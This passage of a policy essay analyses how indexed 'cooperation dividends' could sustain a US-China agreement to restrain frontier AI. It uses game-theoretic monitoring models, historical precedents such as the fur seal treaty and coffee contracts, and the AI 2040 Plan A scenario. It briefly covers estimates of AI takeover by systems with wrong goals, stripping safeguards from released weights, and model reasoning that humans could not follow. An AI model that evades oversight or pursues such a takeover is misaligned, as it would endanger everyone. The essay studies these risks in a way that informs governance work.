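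Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for the monitoring this requires. Before paying for monitoring, each gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1 if the rival discovers the breach in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32%, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

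The cost of monitoring reaches that limit when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. In the example this happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause, and after that the agreement cannot support itself. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date back to month 31.8, when the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries cannot sustain an agreement even at the start. A two-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting brings the date forward to month 10.9, as does computing power that doubles every three months instead of six. Matched safety research would move the date back.

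More evenly matched rivals have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. No agreement between them is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could begin at half that cost. Each chip that China adds to its own supply brings it closer to this position relative to the United States.

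Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model also holds those payoffs fixed while computing power grows, so it does not test an indexed dividend. As a simple extension, suppose the prize for a breakout grows by half each year while the payoffs from cooperating and racing stay the same, roughly as they would with a fixed dividend. By month 6 the countries would need a response window of about 12 months but have only 10.25, so the agreement would fail a year earlier than in the original example.

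If all the payoffs grow by half each year and the cost of monitoring stays the same, the temptation to break out does not change relative to the gain from cooperating, but both countries can afford more inspection. At month 24 they would need a window of only 3.1 months and would have one of 5.7 months. An indexed dividend could therefore keep cooperation going despite the shrinking window, provided that it raised the value of cooperating as fast as the value of breaking out grew, and that inspecting a larger stock of chips did not cost proportionately more.

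A dividend might also provide a penalty that the injured state would be willing to use. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with the underlying scenario's much higher ones, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can then be supported only until month 10.4. Stopping a payment carries no such danger, and the leader could do it on the day it found the breach. If the lost payments were worth enough to the follower, the agreement would not have to depend on a threat to resume the race.

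## Have rewards tied to value held better than fixed ones?

No government has paid another a share of AI's value for holding back, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The most exact evidence comes from the coffee trade, where sellers sign both fixed-price and indexed contracts for the same good. States have seldom tied a reward for restraint to the value of what the recipient gave up, and where they did, other things changed at the same time.

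### Coffee contracts

Coffee mills buy coffee cherries from farmers, process them and sell the beans to importers abroad. Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract to deliver beans later, and borrows against it to pay the farmers. A fixed-price contract sets the price at signing, while the price in an indexed contract follows the New York coffee market until delivery, plus or minus an agreed amount. Courts almost never enforce either kind across borders, so a mill delivers mainly because it wants more business from the importer and the lender.

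Suppose a mill has agreed to sell coffee for a fixed $100,000, and the market price then rises by 60%. The mill could default and sell the same beans to someone else for $160,000, gaining $60,000 but losing its future dealings with the importer and the lender. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello, 2019) estimates that these relationships are worth 44% of the contract's value in the median case, or $44,000 here, so the mill would gain by defaulting. Under an indexed contract, the importer would pay about $160,000 anyway, and the mill would have almost nothing to gain.

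The study used one lender's records of 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries over 12 years. For each contract, it divided the market price at delivery by the price that futures traders, at the time the mill signed, had expected for that date. An unexpected 10% price rise increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by about three percentage points, against an average default rate of 13%. The study found no clear effect on indexed contracts. Much of the difference came from cases where the price ended up 50% to 80% above what traders had expected.

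These defaults might have been involuntary, because a mill with a fixed-price contract could run out of money if farmers charged more when the world price rose. To test this, Blouin and Macchiavello looked at price jumps after the harvest, when mills had already paid the farmers and a higher price could only help them. They compared fixed-price shipments due in the two weeks before a jump with those due in the two weeks after. The default rate was 5.5% before the jump and about 14 percentage points higher after it, while the rate for indexed contracts hardly changed.

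Blouin and Macchiavello conclude that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. Nearly all the defaulting mills were still operating years later, which also suggests few had been in serious trouble. The main measure of default is a loan unpaid or at least 90 days late, because the lender's records don't show missed deliveries directly. Other signs of a broken contract, such as a different importer repaying the loan, showed the same pattern.

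The mills and importers chose their contracts, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. In Blouin and Macchiavello's model, partners with a valuable relationship sign fixed-price contracts, while those with a weaker one choose indexed contracts because they expect a fixed price to fail. If that is right, the indexed contracts held even though the mills that signed them had less to lose by defaulting. But those mills gave up their insurance against a fall in the price, and a state with an indexed dividend would likewise be unprotected if AI's value fell.

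This is good evidence that a fixed reward fails when the temptation rises unexpectedly. It is weaker evidence for an AI dividend of, say, 20%, because an indexed coffee contract pays the mill nearly everything it could get elsewhere, while a 20% dividend would grow with the temptation without matching it. The study also measures only the effect of unexpected price changes, because a mill and an importer can allow for an expected rise when they set a fixed price. Two governments could also write expected growth into a schedule of payments, if they could agree on a forecast.

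### Growing stakes and expected profits

In the coffee trade, the temptation to cheat could grow while the reward for cooperating stayed fixed. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested what happens when the gains from both grow together. They had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play 1,100 short games in pairs, and no student had the same partner twice.

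Each game had two rounds. In each round, a player could either pull some points towards themselves or push three times as many to their partner. If the amount to pull was 5, the players got 15 each if both pushed and 5 each if both pulled. If only one pushed, that player got nothing and the other got 20. The amounts to pull in the two rounds always added up to 10, but the computer varied how much of that came in the second round.

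| Share of the stakes in round two | Players cooperating in round one | Players cooperating in round two | Average total payoff to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

As more of the stakes moved to round two, players cooperated more in round one and less in round two. Andreoni and Samuelson explain this by supposing that many people like to cooperate with others who cooperate. Cooperating in round one persuades a partner that you are such a person, which is more useful when there is more to win in round two. Pairs did best when the second round was worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as the first.

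Mutual cooperation in the first round rarely continued into the second. Of the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds, both players pushed in round one in 232, and both pushed again in only 26 of those. A state might likewise comply while AI is worth little, win its rival's trust, and then break the agreement when it has more to gain.

The experiment is a harsh test of an indexed dividend, though, because the players knew that the second round was the last, like two states that can foresee the year their agreement will fail. It does show that larger stakes do not keep people cooperating if nothing comes afterwards.

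Petrol stations have no such final round. Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory implies that they can collude more easily when they expect demand to grow. Borenstein and Shepard tested this in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (1996), using 72 months of data from 43 cities. For a given level of current demand and costs, margins were higher when the next month's expected demand was higher, and lower when its expected costs were higher.

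In an earlier version of the paper, Borenstein and Shepard (1993), which used data from 59 cities, a 10% increase in the next month's expected demand was associated with a margin about 3.7% higher. One would expect this if future profits keep the stations cooperating. Those profits act as an indexed dividend because they rise with the market.

The evidence on costs is disputed. MacKay and Remer (2019), in *Consumer Inertia and Market Power*, found that petrol retailers began to raise prices about 28 days before an expected cost increase, whereas the theory of collusion predicts a fall. They attribute this to drivers' habit of returning to the same brand, which gives even firms that are competing normally a reason to consider next month when they set prices. Their result does not directly contradict the finding on demand, and Borenstein and Shepard had considered and rejected customer loyalty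 as an explanation for their own results. But high margins before a busy month are weaker evidence of cooperation than they first appeared.

Even if the stations were colluding, they had an easier task than two states restraining AI. Stations post their prices on large signs, so a rival can see a cut and match it the same day. The study also looked only one month ahead.

### A share of the seals

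The closest precedent between states is a treaty about fur seals. The seals spend most of the year at sea but breed on a few North Pacific islands. The largest herd breeds on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska. On land, hunters can take surplus males without slowing the herd's growth, because one male mates with many females. At sea, hunters killed any seal they could hit. *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965* (Riley, 1967) reports that many wounded seals escaped or sank, and that when a female was killed, her pup often died too.

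The United States first tried to stop seal hunting at sea by seizing foreign ships, but in 1893 an arbitration tribunal denied it any authority over seals more than three miles from shore. In 1897 Congress banned Americans from hunting at sea to set an example, but other countries' sealers carried on. By Riley's figures, the catch at sea rose from 24,332 skins that year to 35,191 in 1900. By 1910 the Pribilof herd had fallen below 150,000, from an estimated 2.5 million or more when Russian hunters first found the islands.

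In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, acting for Canada, signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. All four banned their people from hunting seals at sea, apart from indigenous hunters using canoes and traditional weapons. In return, the countries that owned breeding islands shared the skins they took on land:

- The United States and Russia each gave 15% to Canada and 15% to Japan.
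- Japan, which had a smaller herd on Robben Island, gave 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia.

The convention also dealt with two weaknesses of an indexed dividend. The herd needed time to recover, so 15% of the skins would at first be worth little. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recover later by keeping some of their skins. An owner could also avoid paying by killing no seals. If the United States stopped the hunt, it owed Britain and Japan $10,000 each a year, and in years with a hunt it owed each at least 1,000 skins. All these American obligations could lapse if the herd fell below 100,000. Russia and Japan had to kill at least 5% of their seals each year during the last ten years of the initial term, within certain limits.

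The United States suspended commercial killing on the Pribilofs for five years from 1912. After that, Japan's share, before any deductions for the advance, grew with the hunt.

| Year | Skins taken on the Pribilofs | Japan's 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 34,890 | 5,234 |
| 1925 | 19,860 | 2,979 |
| 1930 | 42,500 | 6,375 |
| 1935 | 57,296 | 8,594 |
| 1940 | 65,263 | 9,789 |

By 1940, Canada and Japan's combined share of the Pribilof hunt was about 19,600 skins, more than the 12,671 that all sealers had taken at sea in 1911, the last year before the ban. Both countries were receiving more from the agreement than their fleets had been getting from a shrinking herd, and without paying for ships and crews.

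The herd reached about 1.5 million by the 1930s. Any party could have left the treaty at the end of 1926 by giving a year's notice, but Japan stayed until October 1941, which is the best evidence that the arrangement suited it.

The dividend may still have grown more slowly than the temptation. The herd grew roughly tenfold, while the number of skins taken on land rose a little under fivefold, from 13,586 in 1910 to 65,263 in 1940. If hunters at sea could have caught seals in proportion to the size of the herd, the temptation grew about twice as fast as the dividend. The early counts are rough, so this is only an indication. But it shows the risk of indexing a dividend to something close to the temptation, such as the number of skins taken, since the two can later diverge.

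Japan also argued that the seals had recovered and were now damaging its fisheries, a cost that its share did not cover. A larger herd ate more fish, so this cost, too, grew as the agreement succeeded. Japan's government received the skins, while its fishermen bore the losses. The same could happen in AI if a treasury received the dividend while the country's AI companies gave up the business.

Grew (1940), the American ambassador in Tokyo, sent Washington a translation of Japan's notice of withdrawal. Japan proposed a new treaty that would allow hunting at sea, set the total number of seals at 850,000 and end the sharing of skins. So it was ready to give up its dividend, a share of the skins, in exchange for fewer seals and the right to hunt them at sea.

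Politics may also have mattered. The following year Grew suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the American decision to end the two countries' commercial treaty, or hoping for profits from sealing. But he noted that Japan had been making the same complaints about seals for many years. He doubted that the profits would be large, because import rules would probably keep skins caught at sea out of the American market.

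Those import rules make it hard to credit the percentage alone for the treaty's success. Under the 1911 convention, none of the four countries could import skins taken at sea or let sealing ships use its ports, and any of their navies could seize a ship that broke the ban. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists sharing the catch as one of five ingredients of that success, alongside the ban itself, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterring newcomers. Because all five were in place from the start, nobody can say how long the treaty would have lasted with a fixed payment.

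In 1957 Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States returned to the formula, signing a new convention with similar basic provisions. The Pribilof herd has since declined, partly because the American government deliberately killed females between the 1950s and 1970s. NMFS, the American fisheries agency, recently estimated the stock that includes the Pribilofs at 626,618 seals. An indexed dividend exposes its recipient to decisions like the killing of females, because the payer usually manages the asset.

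The seal treaty also had an advantage that a restraint agreement on AI would lack. Leaving seals alone at sea produced more seals, so restraint created the wealth that paid the dividends. Slowing frontier AI would delay some of AI's value, and the dividends would have to come from what remained. The treaty's percentages also stayed the same for 30 years, whereas Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, adjusted its members' shares as their use of the system changed. European states have quarrelled over mackerel quotas as the fish have moved.

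### Oil left in the ground

Ecuador tried to get many countries to pay jointly for its restraint. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, which the government estimated was about half of what Ecuador would lose. Donors would pay into a trust fund run by the United Nations and receive certificates that Ecuador would have to honour if it later drilled.

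The target was a fixed sum based on an estimate of the oil's value, so it did not rise with the temptation to drill. Oil prices were about 50% higher in 2013 than in 2007. By August 2013, when Correa ended the plan, the fund had received only about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target. Ecuador began pumping the oil in 2016.

Indexing would probably not have saved the plan, even though it looks like a fixed reward that failed as the temptation grew. Donors had paid almost none of the original sum, and an indexed sum would have risen with the price of oil. Each donor could also leave the others to pay, since every country would benefit from lower carbon emissions whether it paid or not. The United States and China would find it harder to avoid paying in a two-party agreement, because if either refused, the other could resume development.

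In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the area, with no foreign payment on offer. So a country's people can want restraint even when their government demands a high price for it. But the vote came seven years after production began, and closing working wells is slow and expensive. Even after drilling has started, the oil not yet extracted is still there when a country changes its mind. But a state that had already trained a much more capable AI model could not easily return to where it was before.

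### A percentage that rises on a schedule

Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes payments grow in a different way. A coastal state that extracts oil, gas or minerals from seabed it has rights to more than 200 nautical miles from its shore must pay a percentage of each site's production. The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, which distributes them among the convention's members. The state pays nothing for a site's first five years of production and 1% in the sixth. The rate then rises by one point a year to 7% in the twelfth year and stays there.

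A site that produced $1 billion worth of oil every year would bring the recipients $10 million in its sixth year and $70 million a year from its twelfth. If the price of oil doubled, so would the payments. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral it extracts does not have to pay.

No state appears to have paid anything yet, because commercial production has not begun in these waters. The article therefore shows that governments can agree to an indexed payment with a rising rate, but not that they will pay it. They agreed in 1982, when any payment was decades away, and many of them had no outer seabed to exploit, so they could only gain from the rule.

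Under Article 82, it is mainly the payer who is tempted to break the deal. A poor landlocked state cannot drill another country's seabed if the payments stop, so the payments are not rewarding it for holding back. The coastal state saves more by refusing to pay as the site becomes more valuable and the rate rises. An AI dividend with a rising rate would also give the paying government a growing reason to stop, and it would have to keep the recipient from breaking out as well.

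### Reactors and fuel oil for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of 1994 rewarded a state for holding back a technology with military value, so it is closer to a restraint agreement on AI. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, a design less suited to making bombs. They would have a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

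These rewards were fixed in quantity. The oil's value changed with its price, but neither the oil nor the reactors were tied to how much North Korea might gain from a bomb. The arrangement also left the reactors until last, and a finished reactor would be worth far more than a few shipments of oil.

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. In that time an international consortium delivered the oil, though often late, and made slow progress on the reactors. It poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002, a few months before the project was originally due to be nearly complete. North Korea had given up plutonium production from the start, and could reasonably wonder whether the reactors, its main reward, would ever arrive.

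In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted this, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil the next month. In December, North Korea expelled the inspectors and moved to restart Yongbyon. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons are promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The consortium abandoned the reactors in 2006, when they were about a third complete. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

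A growing reward might have given North Korea more reason to comply, but the size of the reward does not seem to have decided the outcome. Ray's case for paying more later depends on the recipient believing that the payer will pay. The largest payment was already years behind schedule, so a promise to increase it would have added little. And if North Korea expected to enrich uranium unnoticed, it could hope to collect whatever the consortium delivered, fixed or indexed, and still build a bomb.

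North Korea's bomb is also the closest thing in these cases to a decisive advantage. It made attacking the country much more dangerous, and no later reward has persuaded North Korea to give it up, but the United States could still deter North Korea and restrict its trade. Indexing worked best in the coffee and seal trades, where a party that broke away would still have needed the others. A coffee mill that cheats an importer needs another buyer the next year, and a Japanese sealing fleet would still have wanted customers in America. A state with a decisive advantage in AI, however, would not need its rival.

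## Can access to frontier AI be the dividend?

Governments would have to agree every year on what AI was worth if they paid each other a share of its value in cash. They could avoid that argument by sharing access to the AI itself. A right to use the best permitted model becomes more valuable whenever the model improves, without any change to the terms.

### How access keeps pace

Suppose a treaty entitles China to 10 million hours of work a year from the best American model the treaty permits. If an hour of that work saves a Chinese hospital or factory $10 this year, the right is worth $100 million this year. If next year's model saves $15 an hour, the same right will be worth $150 million.

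Only part of that counts as a dividend, because China has good models of its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay sceptical of a grand bargain between the US and China, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. If AI's value grows by half each year, a model eight months newer is worth about 31% more. Access to it would supply about 24% of the value China gets from AI, assuming China uses AI equally widely either way. That would be just enough in the simplest version of the model above, where each state needs 20%. A six-month lead would supply about 18%, which is too little.

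The percentage stays the same for as long as the lead does, however valuable AI becomes, but it falls to zero if China catches up. Other countries can already choose between suppliers. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), American export controls have led China to concentrate on spreading cheap, near-frontier models whose weights anyone can download.

A government may also value independence more than quality. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks of advanced AI and still prefer less capable AI that they control. They would then place little value on access to an American model, even a much better one.

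### From metered use to model weights

Metered use gives the provider more control than any other form of access. The recipient's software sends requests to the provider's machines, up to some quota. The recipient gets each new model on the day of its release, without needing chips or engineers to run it. If the provider cuts the connection, the recipient keeps only the work already done and whatever its own models have learnt from the answers. The provider can also refuse particular requests and may be able to read all of them, so a Chinese ministry might use such a service to schedule hospital appointments but would be unlikely to use it to plan coastal defence.

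Reserved computing capacity is more dependable. The provider sets aside part of its data centres for the recipient, so other customers cannot crowd the recipient out at busy times. The provider can still take back all of the capacity, since the machines are on its own territory. Whether this reward keeps pace with AI depends on whether the parties agree on a fixed number of chips or a share of the total. A right to 1 million chips out of 10 million is a tenth of the total, but if the total grows a hundredfold, it shrinks to a thousandth. A right to a tenth of the chips would grow with the total.

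A provider could instead host its model in data centres on the recipient's territory. The recipient's data stays at home, and the recipient has physical access to the machines if relations break down. The provider can withhold updates and repairs, but can switch off the installed model only if it still controls the hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, described one way to keep that control in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. He accepts that governments might suspect a hidden way round such a switch.

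With the model's weights, a recipient can run as many copies as its chips allow, retrain them and remove the safeguards. The provider can withhold only future versions. That is still an effective sanction while models improve quickly, because an old model soon falls behind. But if an agreement stops models from improving, the weights stay current and the provider has no better version to withhold, so handing them over gives away much more than it would during a race.

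### The bargain in Plan A

The most detailed proposal to combine restraint with access is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the agreement begins in 2029. The two countries declare their large stocks of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, while existing models remain available to customers. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

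Training restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capability. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but is not a listed author, describes the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still train the models and sell their services, but only in data centres that the other side can monitor. Both powers raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the two powers stop raising the ceiling and set huge numbers of these models to work on making more advanced AI safe. The climb to superintelligence resumes in about 2040, though the pause can last longer if the safety problems remain unsolved.

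The United States and China would share access to their models and publish their research methods, but they would not release the weights. Kokotajlo would withhold them because people without the weights cannot undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The plan would also ban new advanced models with downloadable weights, which would end the main way China spreads its AI today. In a reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo said the plan would still work without that ban.

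Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future AI wealth, part of which reaches their people as small cash payments. Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because few other countries could do much with AI alone. Kokotajlo takes the data centres more seriously, since a country could seize or destroy any on its soil. The United States ends up with 35% of computing power and robots, China with 20% and everyone else with 45%. Hamamoto notes that the 45% goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories, so the countries best able to cause trouble gain most.

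Access does little to enforce the central bargain. If everyone can use the models, a state gains no additional access by complying unless the others would cut it off for cheating. Plan A relies on a harsher penalty, the loss of data centres. Each power builds its new ones where the other can disable or destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Conditional access is more prominent in the scenario's Plan B, in which an American president offers frontier AI to countries that "join us and play by the rules" and treats the rest as adversaries.

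For China, the main reward in Plan A is security against an American victory. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which suits the side that is losing. The United States keeps more computing power than China, though a much smaller share of the world's total than before. But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe their position will improve with time, and that they will not want a deal while they believe this. Better access to American models would give them only a weak reason to change their minds.

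The rules about the ceiling are also incomplete. A treaty can promise the best permitted model without further negotiation, but someone still has to decide what is permitted. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should provide a procedure for such disputes, especially when each side can wreck the other's data centres. Kokotajlo replied that case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be so, but the dividend would then depend on a new negotiation each time a model came near the ceiling.

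Most use of AI under the plan would also be open to inspection. The essay limits private use to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide that could run without keeping any record of what users ask, and another 100 million that could do so part of the time. The scenario has 60 billion in total by 2034. Kokotajlo said the plan could work with far more private use, which would make access worth more to a wary government.

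The plan's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. According to 80,000 Hours, they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Hamamoto reports a range of 3% to 15%, taken from the scenario's own comparison of plans. In that comparison, all five authors who gave estimates thought the most likely outcome was a race at nearly full speed, at 25% to 50%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

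Adopting Plan A would not guarantee success either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. His co-author Eli Lifland gives it a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, compared with 25% for the race. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous model by mistake, and the second most likely is that the deal breaks down.

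### An older offer to other countries

Plan A's terms for other countries resemble those in Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", in which an American-led coalition would also reward its members for regulating AI at home. No such coalition exists, and Trump administration officials have argued for selling American AI abroad instead.

The offer has also lost some of its value. A country that wants capable AI can now download a Chinese model without promising anything. Rhodium Group adds that China is well placed to become the default supplier for robots and other connected machines, particularly in poorer countries that want to build up manufacturing. An American-led coalition would have to offer something better, such as reserved computing power or the newest models.

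### What a freeze can offer

A 2025 proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence takes a stricter approach. Its members, led by the United States and China, would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, until they could develop it safely. People could keep using today's AI. The drafters admit that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they recommend it because they think a race would be worse.

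Members would therefore keep access to good models, but those models would not improve. The value of access would still grow somewhat at first, because the chips that had been training new models could serve customers instead. In Plan S, a similar shutdown in the AI 2040 scenario, this roughly doubles the use of existing models. That gain can happen only once, and afterward the value of access would grow only as more people find uses for the same models and as members add any chips the agreement allows.

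A freeze could still give a growing dividend to a government that fears a race, because the dividend is measured against what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Suppose frozen AI is worth 100 a year to a state, and a race would be worth 80 after allowing for the danger, so the dividend is 20. If a race later becomes so dangerous that it is worth only 60, the dividend rises to 40, although the state receives nothing new. A government that ignores the danger might value the race at 150 and so see the freeze as a loss of 50 a year, which would grow as AI became more promising.

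Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might even be better than its own proposal. It recommends against a shutdown mainly because one would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so", according to Hamamoto. Alexander compares a shutdown to arms control: the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but have now expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the plan's conclusion as a need to keep moving forward and give people "a dividend of sorts".

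Their case against a freeze therefore depends on how long governments could sustain one. Kokotajlo said he would lean much more towards a shutdown if he were convinced such deals could last for decades. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quoted by Zvi, already thinks a shutdown has a chance. He doubts Plan A because he thinks people working with AI on the safety problem would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead.

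### When the ceiling stops rising

Plan A avoids a freeze until 2035, but then it faces the same problem. Access becomes more valuable as the permitted models improve, while the temptation to cheat depends on what a state could build by breaking the rules. Once the ceiling on permitted models stops rising, the temptation can outgrow the value of access.

In the model above, AI's value grows by 50% each year and each state needs a 20% share. If the ceiling stops rising in year 3, the value of permitted AI grows by only 20% a year, through wider use, while the temptation keeps growing by 50%.

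| Year | Value of permitted AI | Temptation | Share of permitted value each state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 338 | 203 | 40% |
| 4 | 405 | 304 | 50% |
| 5 | 486 | 456 | 63% |
| 6 | 583 | 683 | 78% |
| 7 | 700 | 1,025 | 98% |
| 8 | 840 | 1,538 | 122% |

The required share doubles to 40% as soon as the ceiling stops rising, because later payments will grow more slowly. Since both states can use the same model at once, each might get more than half of its value for a while. But by year 8, each would need more than the model's entire value. If both states could foresee this, the agreement could break down long before then.

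Plan A's defenders reply that permitted AI would become much more valuable even under a fixed ceiling. Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that even AI frozen at today's level would, over about 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. In their scenario, the frozen models are as good as top experts, and the number of copies doubles once or twice a year. According to a footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s despite the limits on AI and robots. That growth, about 70% a year, would be fast enough to solve the problem in the table.

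These growth figures are the weakest part of the reply. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who seriously doubted that an economy could grow by 50% in a single year. The scenario's own figures also suggest slower growth during the pause. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only by 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. If each extra chip adds less value than the last, the value of permitted AI would grow more slowly still. For example, if value rose with the square root of the number of chips, it would grow by 12% to 41% a year.

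Even if the growth is real, a state with the right to use the leader's model might get little of it. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, companies in several countries have reached the ceiling, and Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity with many equivalent products. China would have no reason to value an American model no better than its own. The gains would go to whoever had the chips and robots to run more copies. For the dividend to keep growing through a pause, it would have to include a share of computing power as well as access to a model.

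More computing power also makes cheating more attractive. Forethought compares the new data centres to dry tinder stacked beside a fire. The world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a dash to superintelligence about five times as fast. A dash that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

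Suppose the rival needs 30 days to discover a breach and respond. In 2030 it would have 11 months to spare, but by early 2032 the cheating state would finish before the rival could respond. A larger dividend could not make up for this, because the temptation to cheat would jump suddenly when a breach that the rival would probably stop became one that might win a decisive advantage. The response window also shrinks in Gan's model, but computing power grows much faster here.

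Plan A is meant to prevent such a dash by threatening to destroy the cheat's data centres. That penalty grows with AI's value, since the cheat would lose more of its economy. But the country that carries out the threat should expect to lose its own data centres in return. Forethought doubts that a government would accept such a certain and immediate loss, and fears that it would join the race instead. A provider that cut off access would lose only a customer, so its threat would be much easier to believe. But it would do much less to deter a state about to build superintelligence.

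Forethought's alternative is for the agreement to restrict hardware instead, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories but letting software improve slowly. The best permitted model would keep getting better, so the right to use it would still rise in value automatically, and a state that broke the agreement would have far less spare hardware with which to race ahead. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, someone proposed a similar variant and thought that heavy limits on chips alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

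This version suits an access dividend better, but it may be less safe in other ways. People can often read the reasoning of today's large models, but a smaller model made capable by better software might reason in a form nobody could follow. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so a hidden project could benefit from each advance. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but would start with software because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy chips their economies had come to depend on.

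## Can shares of revenue, equity or computing power be the dividend?

The right to use an American model is worth little to China once Chinese models are just as good. A share of what American companies earn from AI would hold its value better, because those companies would still have customers elsewhere. Nearly all proposals to distribute AI profits, company shares or the proceeds of computing power aim to spread wealth more widely rather than to reward a state for holding back.

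### A share of profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known design, in which AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any windfall profits. It defines a windfall as profits above about 1% of the world's economic output. The money would go to causes that benefit people worldwide, such as support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. A company would owe the money whether or not anyone had agreed to limit AI.

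They illustrated the idea with rates that work like income tax bands.

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.41 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of the profit.

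If the same company made $10 trillion that year, it would owe about $1.49 trillion, so doubling its profit would triple the payment. A cooperation dividend with bands like these would be strongly back-loaded. But the bands widen as the world economy grows, so if AI doubled world output along with the company's profit, the payment would only double.

The payments could also take years to become large. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, too little to owe anything, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to reach the 1% band. O'Keefe and colleagues included that band partly so that companies would start with small payments. Small payments would test the arrangement while little was at stake, and make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. Two governments could start small for the same reasons.

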